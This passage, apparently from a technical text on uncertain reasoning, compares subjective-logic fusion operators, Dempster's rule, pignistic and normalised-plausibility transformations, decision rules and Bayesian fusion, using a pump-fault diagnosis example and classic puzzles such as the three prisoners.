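Jøsang prefers the last row for the doctors. *Vagueness maximisation* moves belief from single answers to sets without changing any projected probability. With more than two answers, it first finds the answer whose projected probability is smallest relative to its base rate, here the tumour, and leaves its belief unchanged. It then moves as much belief as it can from the remaining answers to the set that contains them. This gives a belief of 0.99 that the patient has meningitis or concussion, with no belief assigned to either alone. Consensus and compromise fusion gives the same masses, but Jøsang recommends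 the newer method because the older one becomes complicated with many sources.

This summarises the two doctors' opinions well, but it doesn't help anyone choose a treatment now, since meningitis and concussion still have equal projected probabilities. The method also doesn't check whether the sources disagreed. If both doctors had put 0.495 on meningitis, 0.495 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour, they would agree completely, and vagueness maximisation would still move 0.99 to the pair. Jøsang acknowledges that fusing equal opinions this way preserves only their projected probabilities. If the doctors' even split came from good statistics, the method would discard that information.

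A second version adds a little uncertainty. The first doctor now puts 0.98 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour, leaving u = 0.01. The second puts 0.90 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour, leaving u = 0.09. Constraint and cumulative fusion now agree to within about 0.001, with roughly 0.89 on meningitis, 0.09 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. The doctors favour different diseases and agree only on the tumour, with a product of 0.0001. When the opinions were dogmatic, Dempster's rule kept only that product. Now it is much smaller than the 0.088 that meningitis receives before normalisation.

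Another problem with the new result is that it favours the first doctor by nearly ten to one, although both doctors sound almost equally sure. An uncertainty of 0.01 corresponds to 198 observations and 0.09 to about 20, so the outcome depends on the difference between being 99 and 91 per cent committed. Weighted fusion also puts 0.89 on meningitis. Vagueness maximisation then moves 0.17 to the pair and leaves 0.81 on meningitis alone. If the doctors chose their values of u by feel, none of these operators can make the ten-to-one ratio meaningful.

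### More than two sources

Cumulative fusion can take sources one at a time because addition gives the same total in any order. Averaging fusion has to take all the sources at once, because averaging three sources in two steps gives the last one half the weight and leaves the other two to share the rest. For the three opinions above, averaging everything at once gives a belief of 0.509. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.576, while starting with the second and third gives 0.446.

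A system that updates continuously can run into this problem without anyone noticing. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracking how far to trust a neural network, includes a proof that repeatedly averaging a non-dogmatic opinion with the same new opinion brings it ever closer to the new one. If the new opinion is vacuous, as it could be when a sensor reports nothing, each step halves the stored evidence. After three such steps, an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), based on 8 observations, is down to one observation, and u has risen to 0.67.

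Van der Heijden and colleagues give formulas for weighted fusion, consensus and compromise fusion, and constraint fusion that combine all the sources in one operation. In constraint fusion, the order in which sources are combined affects the averaged base rates but not the masses. For averaging fusion, an analyst who receives reports one by one can also keep a running total of the evidence and a count of the sources, and divide only when someone needs the result. Uncertainty maximisation has to wait until all the sources have reported.

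Dogmatic opinions (those with u = 0) need separate formulas because their evidence is infinite. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that the definitions of cumulative and averaging fusion published by Jøsang and two co-authors in 2017 could divide by zero. Those definitions used the ordinary formula whenever at least one source had some uncertainty. That formula multiplies each source's belief by the uncertainties of all the others. If two sources have u = 0 and a third does not, every product is zero, and so is the denominator. Tests with only two sources would not reveal this error. David Köhler found the inconsistency while working on a software implementation.

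The corrected definition uses the ordinary formula only when every u is above 0. If any u is 0, it discards the sources with finite evidence and averages the dogmatic ones. The weights in that average depend on how fast each source's uncertainty is assumed to approach zero, and are equal by default. Programmers who want unequal weights will need to derive them afresh, because both papers give a source's weight as its own u divided by the sum of the u values. That favours the less certain source, whereas the limit of the ordinary formula requires weights proportional to 1/u.

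No fusion operator can detect whether evidence has already been counted. Alvim and colleagues modelled a social network in which people repeatedly discount one another's opinions by trust and fuse them with their own. They found that none of the three counting operators had the properties they wanted for a rational update. Suppose, for example, that two people who trust each other completely each start with 3 separate observations supporting a statement, and use cumulative fusion to combine their opinions once a day. Their counts double each day, so after five days each has the equivalent of 96 observations and an uncertainty of 0.02, although nobody has observed anything new. Averaging fusion prevents this growth, but it leaves each person with the equivalent of 3 observations, although they have 6 between them.

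### The 2014 critique and the reply

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* that they could not recommend subjective logic for fusion. One of their objections is that cumulative fusion leaves out the products b₁·b₂ and d₁·d₂. They argue that when two sources both support x, the product of their beliefs should go to x, just as the product of one source's belief and the other's uncertainty does. They call it illogical for the rule to treat agreement the same way as contradiction.

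The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes that fusion means intersecting sets. When opinions represent counts of observations, cumulative fusion adds the counts, so agreement already raises belief. Two beliefs of 0.6 become 0.75, which is correct for six favourable observations and none against when W = 2. The objection is stronger against one of Jøsang's own examples, in which cumulative fusion merges the testimony of independent witnesses about whether the accused was at the crime scene. For two witnesses who are each reliable with probability 0.6, Hooper's figure of 0.84 is correct, and cumulative fusion would understate the strength of their combined testimony.

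The critique's other main objection is that Jøsang had linked opinions to Beta distributions in three different ways:

| Version | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 + b/u | 1 + d/u |
| 2003 and 2004 | 2a + 2b/u | 2(1 − a) + 2d/u |
| 2013 book draft, as the critics quote it | 1 + W·b/u | 1 + W·d/u |

Dezert and colleagues ask which version, if any, is correct. For the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5), the projected probability is 0.70, but the first version gives a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.67. The second gives the correct mean of 0.70. The third agrees with the second only when W = 2 and the base rate is 0.5.

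Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that Jøsang's 2016 book settles the matter with one clear mapping. This mapping matches the second version, with W in place of the fixed 2, and Jøsang's 2018 article uses it too. They are right about this. The inconsistency also mattered less for fusion than the critics suggest. In all three versions the evidence is proportional to b/u, so adding it leads to the same cumulative formula. The choice of mapping changes how many observations an opinion is said to represent, but not the fused masses. Van der Heijden and colleagues also cite the continued publication of work on subjective logic as evidence that the concerns have been resolved. This argument is weaker, since a method can be popular and still have the flaw.

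The critics also noticed that the second mapping cannot be reversed. A Beta distribution with α = 7 and β = 3 could come from the opinion above or from (0.58, 0.22, 0.20, 0.6). The later notation makes the conversion reversible by keeping the evidence counts and the base rate separate, but software that stores only α and β loses the base rate and can't recover the opinion.

Fusion is also a problem when sources have different base rates. Dezert and colleagues argue that such sources must be using different frames and should not be fused directly. That conclusion followed when a base rate depended only on how many answers a set contained. A base rate is now a prior probability, so two sources can share a frame and still have different base rates. Averaging the two is convenient, but the team would do better to find out which population each one describes.

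Dezert and colleagues object to how subjective logic reduces several answers to a yes/no question, and the choice of method affects the resulting values. In their example with three answers, belief in A is 0.10, belief against it is 0.40 and 0.50 is uncommitted. A method that Jøsang introduced in 2003 changes this to (0.15, 0.40, 0.45), which keeps the base rate at 1/3 and the projected probability at 0.30. Dezert and colleagues find no serious justification for its formula. They propose reducing the uncertainty in line with the fall in Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, which gives (0.21, 0.51, 0.28). They add that their own method's practical value has yet to be shown.

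The three uncertainties of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.28 correspond to about 2.0, 2.4 and 5.1 observations. Narrowing the question before fusing therefore makes the source's weight depend on the reduction method. The team can avoid this by fusing on the full frame and then narrowing the question.

The team can ask what experience an expert's uncertainty is based on, although the 2016 mapping does not settle whether an uncertainty chosen by judgement can be treated as a count of observations. An expert who gives u = 0.05 is claiming the equivalent of 38 observations. If the expert can recall only four similar pumps, u should be about 0.33.

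## From fused belief to a decision

Dempster's rule combined the pump team's three reports into masses of 0.429 on {a} (a worn bearing), 0.286 on {b} (a misaligned shaft), 0.200 on {a, b}, and 0.086 on Θ, which also includes c (a failing motor). The team now has to decide whether to stop the machine. Suppose stopping costs 1, whatever the fault. Continuing to run the machine costs nothing if the bearing or the shaft is at fault, because either can wait for the next planned service, but it costs 20 if the motor is failing.

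If the probability of c is p, carrying on has an expected loss of 20p, so the team should stop when p is above 1/20 = 0.05. The fused masses don't give a single value for p, only a belief in c of 0 and a plausibility of 0.086, and the break-even value of 0.05 lies between the two. The decision therefore depends on how the team treats the mass on "don't know", and the masses don't determine that.

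### Three probabilities from the same masses

Smets's pignistic probability uses equal shares:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, summing over all sets A that contain x.

Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy recommend *normalised plausibility*, which rescales the plausibilities of the single answers so that they sum to 1:

PlP(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y}), summing over all answers y.

The plausibilities are 0.714, 0.571 and 0.086, which sum to 1.371, so the motor gets 0.086 / 1.371 = 0.0625. The projected probability uses base rates instead. The plant's base rate of 0.2 for the motor gives 0.2 × 0.086 = 0.017.

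| Method | Bearing | Shaft | Motor | Expected loss of carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 0.557 | 0.414 | 0.029 | 0.57 | Carry on |
| Normalised plausibility | 0.521 | 0.417 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | Stop |
| Projected, plant's base rates | 0.630 | 0.353 | 0.017 | 0.34 | Carry on |

All three methods rank the faults in the same order, so a team that only wants the most likely fault could use any of them. But they differ by a factor of nearly four on the motor fault, which is unlikely but costs the most.

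### The case for the pignistic probability

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, distinguishes a "credal" level, where a person holds beliefs, from a "pignistic" level (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet), where the person acts on them. He accepts the Bayesian argument that coherent decisions require a probability function, but denies that this function must also represent the person's beliefs, since people hold beliefs about many things they never have to act on. The masses therefore stay in use until someone needs to make a decision, and the probability function is used only for that decision.

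Smets (2013) argues for equal division in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a paper from about 1990. He considers a random device that selects one of two belief states. A person can turn each belief state into a probability and then average the two, or average the beliefs first and then convert the result. Smets requires both routes to give the same probabilities, a property called linearity. He also requires that relabelling the answers changes nothing, that an impossible answer gets probability 0, and that beliefs already forming a probability function stay as they are. Only the pignistic transformation meets all these conditions.

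An example from Smets illustrates the linearity requirement. A mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin, picking Mary on heads and either Peter or Paul, by an unknown method, on tails. The masses are therefore 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. Mary's probability is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so linearity requires the average, 0.5, which is also her pignistic probability. Each suspect has a plausibility of 0.5, so normalising the plausibilities gives each of them 1/3, and Mary's probability is then too low.

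Linearity was at first an axiom that few people found compelling. Smets (2005) then argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept linearity. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls this argument complex and wants it critically re-examined. The coin is good evidence for Mary's 0.5. The equal split between Peter and Paul has less support, because it comes from the relabelling condition and would be wrong if the boss always picked Peter.

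The main objection to equal division is that the result depends on how finely someone has divided the frame. Suppose the team replaces "failing motor" with three kinds of motor failure. Θ now has five answers, three of them motor faults, so the motor's share of the 0.086 rises from one third to three fifths. Its pignistic probability rises to 0.051 and the expected loss to 1.03, so the team stops the machine only because the list of faults is longer. Denœux illustrates the same problem with an investor who knows nothing about the economy and averages payoffs over three scenarios. Splitting one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars changes which share the investor should buy.

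Smets answered that the decision-maker must first choose a "betting frame". That is sound advice, but it makes the choice of frame a design decision that can determine the outcome. Denœux notes that people often overlook this decision.

Base rates from records avoid this problem, and the expected loss stays at 0.34 however finely the team divides the motor faults. The team would stop the machine only if the motor's base rate exceeded 0.58. However, these base rates are reliable only if the records describe pumps like this one. If the records cover only pumps that ran badly but lasted until the next service, they leave out the motors that burned out.

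### The case for normalised plausibility

Frans Voorbraak originally proposed normalised plausibility as an approximation to save computing time, according to *Visions of a generalized probability theory*. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, defend it as the correct translation of a belief function because it agrees with Dempster's rule. An analyst gets the same result whether they combine the sources and then normalise, or normalise each source and then multiply the probabilities.

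For the three pump reports, multiplying the plausibilities and rescaling gives the same result as fusing the beliefs first. The plausibilities of a, b and c are (1, 0.4, 0.4) for the oil sample, (1, 1, 0.3) for the vibration switch and (0.5, 1, 0.5) for the gauge. Multiplying them answer by answer gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.521, 0.417 and 0.0625, as in the table. This works because the plausibility of a single answer equals its commonality, and Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities. Multiplying and rescaling pignistic probabilities instead gives the motor 0.023, whereas its pignistic probability after fusion is 0.029. *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) describes normalised plausibility as the only transformation that gives the same result either way.

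The choice between normalised plausibilities and pignistic probabilities can reverse a conclusion. In one of Cobb and Shenoy's examples, 30 sensors classify a target as friend or foe. Eleven of them work with probability 0.99, and ten of those indicate a friend. The other 19 work with probability 0.9, and 18 of those indicate a foe. Dempster's rule makes "friend" about ten times as likely as "foe", and multiplying the sensors' normalised plausibilities gives the same ratio. Multiplying their pignistic probabilities instead makes "foe" about eleven times as likely as "friend".

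Smets would reply that the analyst should combine all 30 sensors before transforming, which also gives a pignistic probability of 0.91 for a friend. Cobb and Shenoy object that real decisions and new evidence alternate, so the two levels cannot stay separate. But a program that stores the masses can calculate a probability for each decision and still combine later evidence with the stored masses. Cobb and Shenoy's example is a strong argument against transforming too early, and a good reason to use normalised plausibility when a system has to pass probabilities to another program that will multiply them. It is less useful for deciding how to transform the masses in the last step before an action.

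Normalised plausibility has a serious weakness for that last step, as an example by Smets shows. There are 70 possible answers, with a mass of 0.30 on the first, 0.01 on the second and 0.69 on the set of all answers except the first. The first answer's belief, plausibility and pignistic probability are all 0.30, but its normalised plausibility is 0.006, because the plausibility of each of the other 69 answers includes the full mass of 0.69.

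Cobb and Shenoy accept this result. They point out that if 500 independent sources all had these masses, Dempster's rule would put nearly all the mass on the second answer, which also has the highest normalised plausibility. They also argue that a probability needs to stay between belief and plausibility only if those are bounds on a true probability, an interpretation they consider incompatible with Dempster's rule. But someone deciding today has only one such source, and 0.006 is too low a probability for an answer with 0.30 of direct support. Denœux knows of no argument for using normalised plausibility to make decisions, as opposed to approximating a belief function.

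The result also depends on the frame. If the team splits the worn bearing into inner-ring and outer-ring wear, the sum of the plausibilities rises and the motor's share falls to 0.041, so the expected loss drops to 0.82 and the team carries on. If the team splits the motor fault in two instead, the two halves together get 0.118, which is more than the plausibility of a motor fault of either kind. *Belief Evolution Network-based Probability Transformation and Fusion* (2021) checks the common transformations against three requirements, including that the probability stay between belief and plausibility, and finds that none meets all three.

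### The betting argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each of which a person accepts as fair, that together guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing that anyone who violates the probability axioms is open to one. Critics use this result against belief functions, whose values do not add up as probabilities do. This objection is narrower than Judea Pearl's general critique of Dempster-Shafer theory.

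In the pump example, belief in a worn bearing is 0.429 and belief in some other fault is 0.286. Suppose the team treats these as fair prices, at which it will either buy or sell. A bookmaker buys from the team one ticket that pays 1 if the bearing is worn and another that pays 1 if it isn't. The team collects 0.714 and pays out 1 either way, so it loses 0.286.

This loss arises only if the team sells at its belief. The team could avoid it by treating belief as the most it would pay for a ticket and plausibility as the least it would accept, but it would then refuse any trade at prices between 0.429 and 0.714. Smets replies that people bet only after transforming their beliefs into pignistic probabilities. These are 0.557 for "worn" and 0.443 for "not worn", which sum to 1, so betting at these prices avoids the loss. Normalised plausibilities also sum to 1, so the simple betting argument gives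 no reason to prefer one transformation over the other.

Smets's reply holds for bets that someone places at one time on one frame. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, retell his story of a power-plant guard who knows nothing about two circuits. Circuit C has two possible states and circuit D has three, so the guard's pignistic probability is 1/2 for state C1 and 1/3 for state D1. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 occurs exactly when D1 does. If he keeps both probabilities as his betting prices, a bookmaker can sell him a ticket on C1 for 1/2 and buy one from him on D1 for 1/3. The payouts cancel, and the guard loses 1/6. He can prevent this by choosing a single frame for both circuits.

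Betting at pignistic probabilities can also lead to a sure loss when new evidence arrives. Suppose a prosecutor bets this way on the mafia case and will learn tomorrow whether Peter did it. Today Mary has 0.5 and Paul 0.25, so a bet on Mary that lapses if Peter is guilty has a fair price of 2/3. If Peter turns out to be innocent, Dempster's rule moves the mass on {Peter, Paul} to Paul, and the price of a bet on Mary falls to 1/2. A bookmaker who sells at 2/3 and buys back at 1/2 gains 1/6 if Peter is innocent. With a side bet on Peter's innocence, the bookmaker can spread this gain so that the prosecutor loses 1/8 either way. Normalised plausibility avoids this loss because it gives a price of 1/2 on both days.

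Denœux reports that Paul Snow questioned in 1998 whether Smets's model avoids sure losses, and that Smets wrote a rebuttal which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* never published. In *Coherence in the aggregate*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni instead devise a betting method for belief functions themselves. The pump team can lose money in a similar way, even though it places no bets. If the day shift uses a list of three faults and the night shift a list of five, one shift will restart machines that the other has just stopped.

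### Rules that keep the interval

The team can also work directly with the range of expected losses. If L(x) is the loss from an action when the true answer is x, then

best case = Σ m(A) · min L(x),  worst case = Σ m(A) · max L(x),

with the minimum and maximum taken over the answers x in A. For carrying on, only Θ contains the motor, so the range runs from 0 to 0.086 × 20 = 1.71. Stopping always costs 1. A team that minimises the worst case stops, and one that minimises the best case carries on.

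Both extremes lead to bad decisions when evidence is missing. If every sensor is dead, all the mass lies on Θ and the range runs from 0 to 20. A best-case team would then run the pump however costly a failure might be. A worst-case team would stop every pump whose motor nobody had recently examined, even if motors almost never fail.

The *Hurwicz rule* mixes the two:

loss = α · worst case + (1 − α) · best case,

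where α, the pessimism index, lies between 0 and 1. Here the team stops if α is above 0.58. This is the same threshold as for the motor's base rate, because α and the base rate both multiply the same 0.086. The plant's records give the team a reason to set the base rate at 0.2, whereas α describes an attitude to ambiguity, and two careful people may disagree about it. Thomas Strat suggested reading α as the person's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly, which brings it closer to a base rate.

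Jean-Yves Jaffray gave the best-known argument for rules of this type. He applied the standard axioms of expected utility to belief functions and added one more: if the worst and best outcomes in one set are each at least as good as those in another, a person who knows nothing else should like the first set at least as much. Only the worst and best outcomes in each set then matter, which excludes the pignistic rule. His axioms allow α to vary with the outcomes involved. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) also objects that Smets's theory has no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity. For some users this is an advantage, because nobody can adjust such a parameter to get the answer they want.

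Ronald Yager adapted another rule, which minimises regret. The regret of an action is its loss minus the smallest loss available for the same fault. Carrying on has a regret of 19 if the motor is failing, so its expected maximum regret is 0.086 × 19 = 1.63. Stopping has a regret of 1 whenever the motor is sound, and every set with mass includes a fault that leaves the motor sound, so its expected maximum regret is 1. Stopping is therefore the better choice under this rule. The rule's known flaw is that adding a third option, even one that nobody chooses, can reverse the order of the first two.

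Some rules leave actions unranked. *Interval dominance* removes an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. The range from 0 to 1.71 includes 1, so the rule keeps both of the team's options. It can also keep clearly bad options. Suppose a third option is to carry on and also spend 0.1 on unnecessary gaskets. Its range, from 0.1 to 1.81, overlaps the range for simply carrying on, so the rule keeps it even though it costs 0.1 more in every case.

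The *maximality* rule corrects this by taking the difference between two actions under each probability the masses allow, and it discards the gaskets. It still can't rank carrying on against stopping, because their difference ranges from −1 to 0.71. Leaving them unranked reflects the evidence accurately, but the pump is running in the meantime, so the team has in effect chosen to carry on.

### Asking for more evidence

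When two actions are left unranked, a better response is to look for a third. Suppose an electrician can test the motor at a loss of 0.2 and the test is always right. The team then stops only if the motor is failing, so testing has an expected loss of 0.2 + p.

| Probability of a failing motor | Carry on | Stop | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 (projected) | 0.34 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.029 (pignistic) | 0.57 | 1 | 0.23 |
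| 0.0625 (normalised plausibility) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.086 (plausibility) | 1.71 | 1 | 0.29 |

Testing has the lowest expected loss in every row, so the choice of transformation no longer affects the decision. Even interval dominance now rules out stopping, which costs 1, while testing costs at most 0.29. Carrying on without a test would be cheaper than testing only if p were below about 0.011. If the electrician misses one failing motor in ten, the expected loss of testing rises to 0.2 + 2.9p, which is still only 0.45 in the worst row. The transformation does affect the most the team should pay for a perfect test, which is 0.33 with the projected probability, 0.54 with the pignistic probability and 0.94 with normalised plausibility.

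Many systems ask for help whenever the uncertainty mass u exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.2. That rule would let this pump through, since u is only 0.086. If b and u belong to the opinion that the motor is failing, S is the cost of stopping and M the cost of missing the fault, the missing evidence could change the decision when

b < S/M < b + u.

Here 0 < 0.05 < 0.086, so the team should consider a test. If a missed fault cost 5 instead of 20, the break-even value would be 0.2, and the team could carry on without a test however it assigned the remaining 0.086.

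The response should be different when u is small and the probability is near the break-even value. If thousands of readings put the probability that a motor is failing at almost exactly 0.05, more readings of the same kind will barely change it, and stopping the motor has about the same expected cost as letting it run. Asking a person helps only if that person can examine something the sensors did not, such as the motor's windings.

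Fusion also makes u smaller. Each of the three sources left at least 0.3 on Θ, but the combined result leaves only 0.086. A threshold on u that worked for single sensors will flag almost nothing after ten are combined, even if all ten rely on the same cable. A system should also have a separate trigger for high conflict, because u does not measure it.

A system can abstain in part by naming a set of answers. In a paper that he wrote in 1982 and published in 2016, Shafer proposed basing decisions on goals instead of utilities. Denœux applies this to classification, where the goals are to name a set that contains the truth and has at most one, two or three members. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on those goals, naming the set C scores

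U(C) = [Bel(C) + Pl(C)] · Σ w_k, summing over k from the size of C to 3.

With Denœux's weights of 1, 1 and 2, "bearing or shaft" scores 5.74 for the pump, "bearing" 4.57 and the whole frame 4. The system would report the pair and leave the mechanic to find out which part is at fault. "Bearing" alone would score highest if w₁ were above about 2.03. The weights must reflect how much a precise answer is worth to the mechanic. The score doesn't account for the fact that missing a motor fault is far worse than missing a shaft fault.

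### Setting and testing the threshold

The cost formula gives a starting threshold, but it assumes that the masses are well calibrated, so the team should try several thresholds on past cases with known faults. Suppose it has 1,000 such cases, 20 of them with failing motors, and sends a pump to the electrician when the plausibility of a motor fault exceeds the threshold. A test costs 0.2, the stop for a failing motor that the test finds costs 1, and a missed failing motor costs 20.

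| Threshold on plausibility | Pumps tested | Failing motors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60 | 8 | 184 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 3 | 107 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 0 | 140 |

The threshold of 0.05 has the lowest cost in these invented figures, but it beats 0.10 by 8, less than the cost of one missed motor, so a slightly different sample could reverse their order. The team should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its cost on another, because the lowest figure in a table like this is partly due to chance.

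It should also check whether the uncertainty mass adds anything. One way is to use a simpler score, such as an ordinary classifier's probability that a motor is failing, to refer the same number of pumps, and then compare the costs. If the simpler score does as well, the uncertainty mass is not helping with this decision.

It takes many cases to show that a fault is rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the pumps left running have failing motors, the team must examine at least 59 of them and find no failing motors. The 59 must be a random sample of the pumps that the system did not refer, so the team has to pay for some tests that the threshold would have avoided.

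The people who receive the referrals need testing too. An electrician who is right in 95 per cent of all cases may do much worse on the hard ones referred to her, and worse still if the system sends 300 a week when she has time for 100. The team should measure her error rate on referred pumps at the expected workload and use that figure in the cost calculation. It should also give the system some cases from outside the frame, such as cavitation or an unplugged sensor, and check that the system refers them.

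## Belief functions compared with Bayesian probability

A team that knows how common each fault is, and how often each source errs, doesn't need belief masses. It can use ordinary Bayesian fusion, which multiplies each fault's prior probability by the probability of the reports given that fault, then rescales the results to sum to one. This sometimes gives the same answer as Dempster's rule. When the answers differ, it is usually because the input numbers mean different things.

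### Where the two rules agree

When every source puts all its mass on single answers, Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' numbers answer by answer and rescales. Bayesian fusion has one extra step. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *Why Dempster's rule doesn't behave as Bayes rule with Informative Priors*, write it for two reports Z₁ and Z₂ as

P(x | Z₁, Z₂) ∝ P(x | Z₁) · P(x | Z₂) / P(x).

The formula requires the two reports to be independent given the true answer. With a uniform prior, P(x) is the same for every answer and cancels, which leaves Dempster's rule. For example, if two classifiers with uniform priors assign probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to the bearing, shaft and motor, both rules give about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06).

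The rules can also agree when the sources put mass on larger sets. Judea Pearl, the best-known Bayesian critic of belief functions, shows in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that combining an ordinary prior with a source's masses by Dempster's rule gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule with each answer's plausibility as its likelihood. The three pump reports give the bearing, shaft and motor combined plausibilities in the ratio 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.06. Multiplying these by the plant's prior of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.20 and 0.03. Dempster's rule gives the same figures if the team adds the plant's records as a fourth source.

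Pearl therefore asks why anyone should keep a mass for every subset of answers when one likelihood per answer would serve the same purpose. The masses contain more information, but the extra information no longer affects the result once they are combined with a prior.

### A prior counted twice

Suppose one pump in ten has a leaking seal. Two inspectors with separate evidence both start from this prior of 0.1, and each arrives at a posterior of 0.5. Each inspector's evidence moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so it favours a leak by nine to one. Together their evidence favours a leak by 81 to one, which turns odds of 1:9 into 9:1, or a probability of 0.9.

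If the team enters the two posteriors as masses, Dempster's rule gives 0.5. Both posteriors already contain the low prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Adding the prior as a third source counts it three times and worsens the result to 0.1.

*Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* concludes that the two rules are compatible only when all the masses lie on single answers and the prior is uniform or vacuous. This is correct if the inputs are posteriors, but Shafer's theory requires separate bodies of evidence, and two posteriors that share a prior are not separate. Evidence that favours a leak by nine to one has plausibilities of 1 for "leak" and 1/9 for "no leak", which correspond to masses of 8/9 on "leak" and 1/9 on the whole frame. Combining two such sources with a single prior of 0.1 by Dempster's rule gives a leak probability of 0.9, the same as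 the Bayesian answer.

Mahler (2011), in *Dempster's combination is a special case of Bayes' rule*, argues that updating on a measurement with Dempster's rule is one form of Bayesian updating. This is compatible with Dezert and colleagues' position that Dempster's rule doesn't generalise Bayes' rule, since a special case of a rule need not be a generalisation of it.

Subjective logic keeps the base rate separate from the evidence, which prevents the double counting but doesn't reproduce Bayes' rule. With a base rate of 0.1 and no disbelief, a projected probability of 0.5 corresponds to the opinion (0.44, 0, 0.56, 0.1). The table shows the result of combining two such opinions, alongside the results from the other methods.

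| Method | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| Bayesian fusion of the two posteriors | 0.90 |
| Dempster's rule on the two posteriors | 0.50 |
| Dempster's rule, with the prior as a third source | 0.10 |
| Dempster's rule on two likelihoods and one prior | 0.90 |
| Constraint fusion of the two opinions | 0.72 |
| Cumulative fusion of the two opinions | 0.65 |

Subjective logic applies the base rate only to the uncommitted mass, whereas Bayes' rule applies the prior to everything. A separate base rate also has no effect if an inspector enters the posterior as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.1), because the uncommitted mass is zero and the prior is already included in the belief (b) and disbelief (d).

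### The three prisoners

The three prisoners puzzle, in which a biased message makes Dempster's rule fail, also shows how each method handles a missing probability. One of Art, Bob and Carl will die, each with probability 1/3. The guard, who can't name Art, says that Carl will go free.

If Bob is the one who will die, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is, the guard could have named either of the others, and Art doesn't know how he would choose. Let α be the probability that the guard names Carl in that case. By Bayes' rule,

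P(Art dies | guard names Carl) = (α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α).

If the guard is unbiased, α = 1/2 and Art's probability of dying is 1/3. Art has learned nothing about his own fate, but Bob's probability of dying has risen to 2/3. As α varies from 0 to 1, Art's probability of dying ranges from 0 to 1/2.

To apply Dempster's rule, Art needs a frame that records both who dies and whom the guard names. Because α is unknown, the mass of 1/3 on Art's death is not divided between the two possibilities it covers, that the guard names Bob and that he names Carl. When the guard names Carl, the whole 1/3 moves to the possibility that Art dies and the guard names Carl. Bob's death keeps its mass of 1/3, Carl's death becomes impossible, and rescaling gives Art's death and Bob's death a mass of 1/2 each.

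Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, a paper from 1990, explain where the 1/2 comes from. Moving all the mass is equivalent to assuming that the guard names Carl whenever he can, so that α = 1. But the rule would also have given 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, and that requires him to name Bob whenever he can, which contradicts the first assumption.

Fagin and Halpern instead condition every probability function that lies within the bounds, and take the lowest and highest results:

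Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not A ∩ B)],

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not A ∩ B)].

For Art this gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2, the same range as before.

According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade defend 1/2 by reasoning that Art began with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. Pearl replies that the two are no longer equally likely, because the guard could have named Bob and didn't, while he could never have named Art. Pearl imagines Art asking 1,000 guards who know nothing of one another. If they all name Carl, the obvious explanation is that none of them could name Bob. If even ten unbiased guards all name Carl, Art's probability of dying falls to 1/1,025, but Dempster's rule still gives 1/2 however many guards Art asks.

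Shafer agrees that the rule doesn't apply here, but he doesn't think Bayes' rule automatically does. If Art has no evidence about how the guard chooses, he has no good Bayesian argument for 1/3. Pearl thinks it is better to make a reasonable assumption about how the guard chooses, or to try several, than to leave the guard's choice out. Pearl has the better case for this puzzle, because even a rough assumption about the guards lets Art use the 1,000 answers. If the guards all share an unknown α and Art considers every value equally likely, his probability after 1,000 answers is 1/1,002.

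### What a degree of belief means

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, read a belief function either as a generalised probability, with belief and plausibility as bounds, or as a representation of evidence, which turns a prior probability into a posterior one. They argue that updating a belief function makes sense on the first reading and combining two belief functions makes sense on the second, and that many of the theory's known problems come from confusing the two readings.

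Pearl offers a third reading, in which belief is the probability that a claim is provable. Each set with mass corresponds to a possible list of assumptions, and belief in A is the total probability of the lists that imply A. Dempster's rule joins one list from each source and discards the contradictory pairs. Pearl accepts this as a clear account of what the rule computes, but doubts that people often want to know the probability that a claim is provable. An engineer diagnosing a circuit, for example, usually wants to know the probability that a component is faulty rather than the probability that the evidence proves it.

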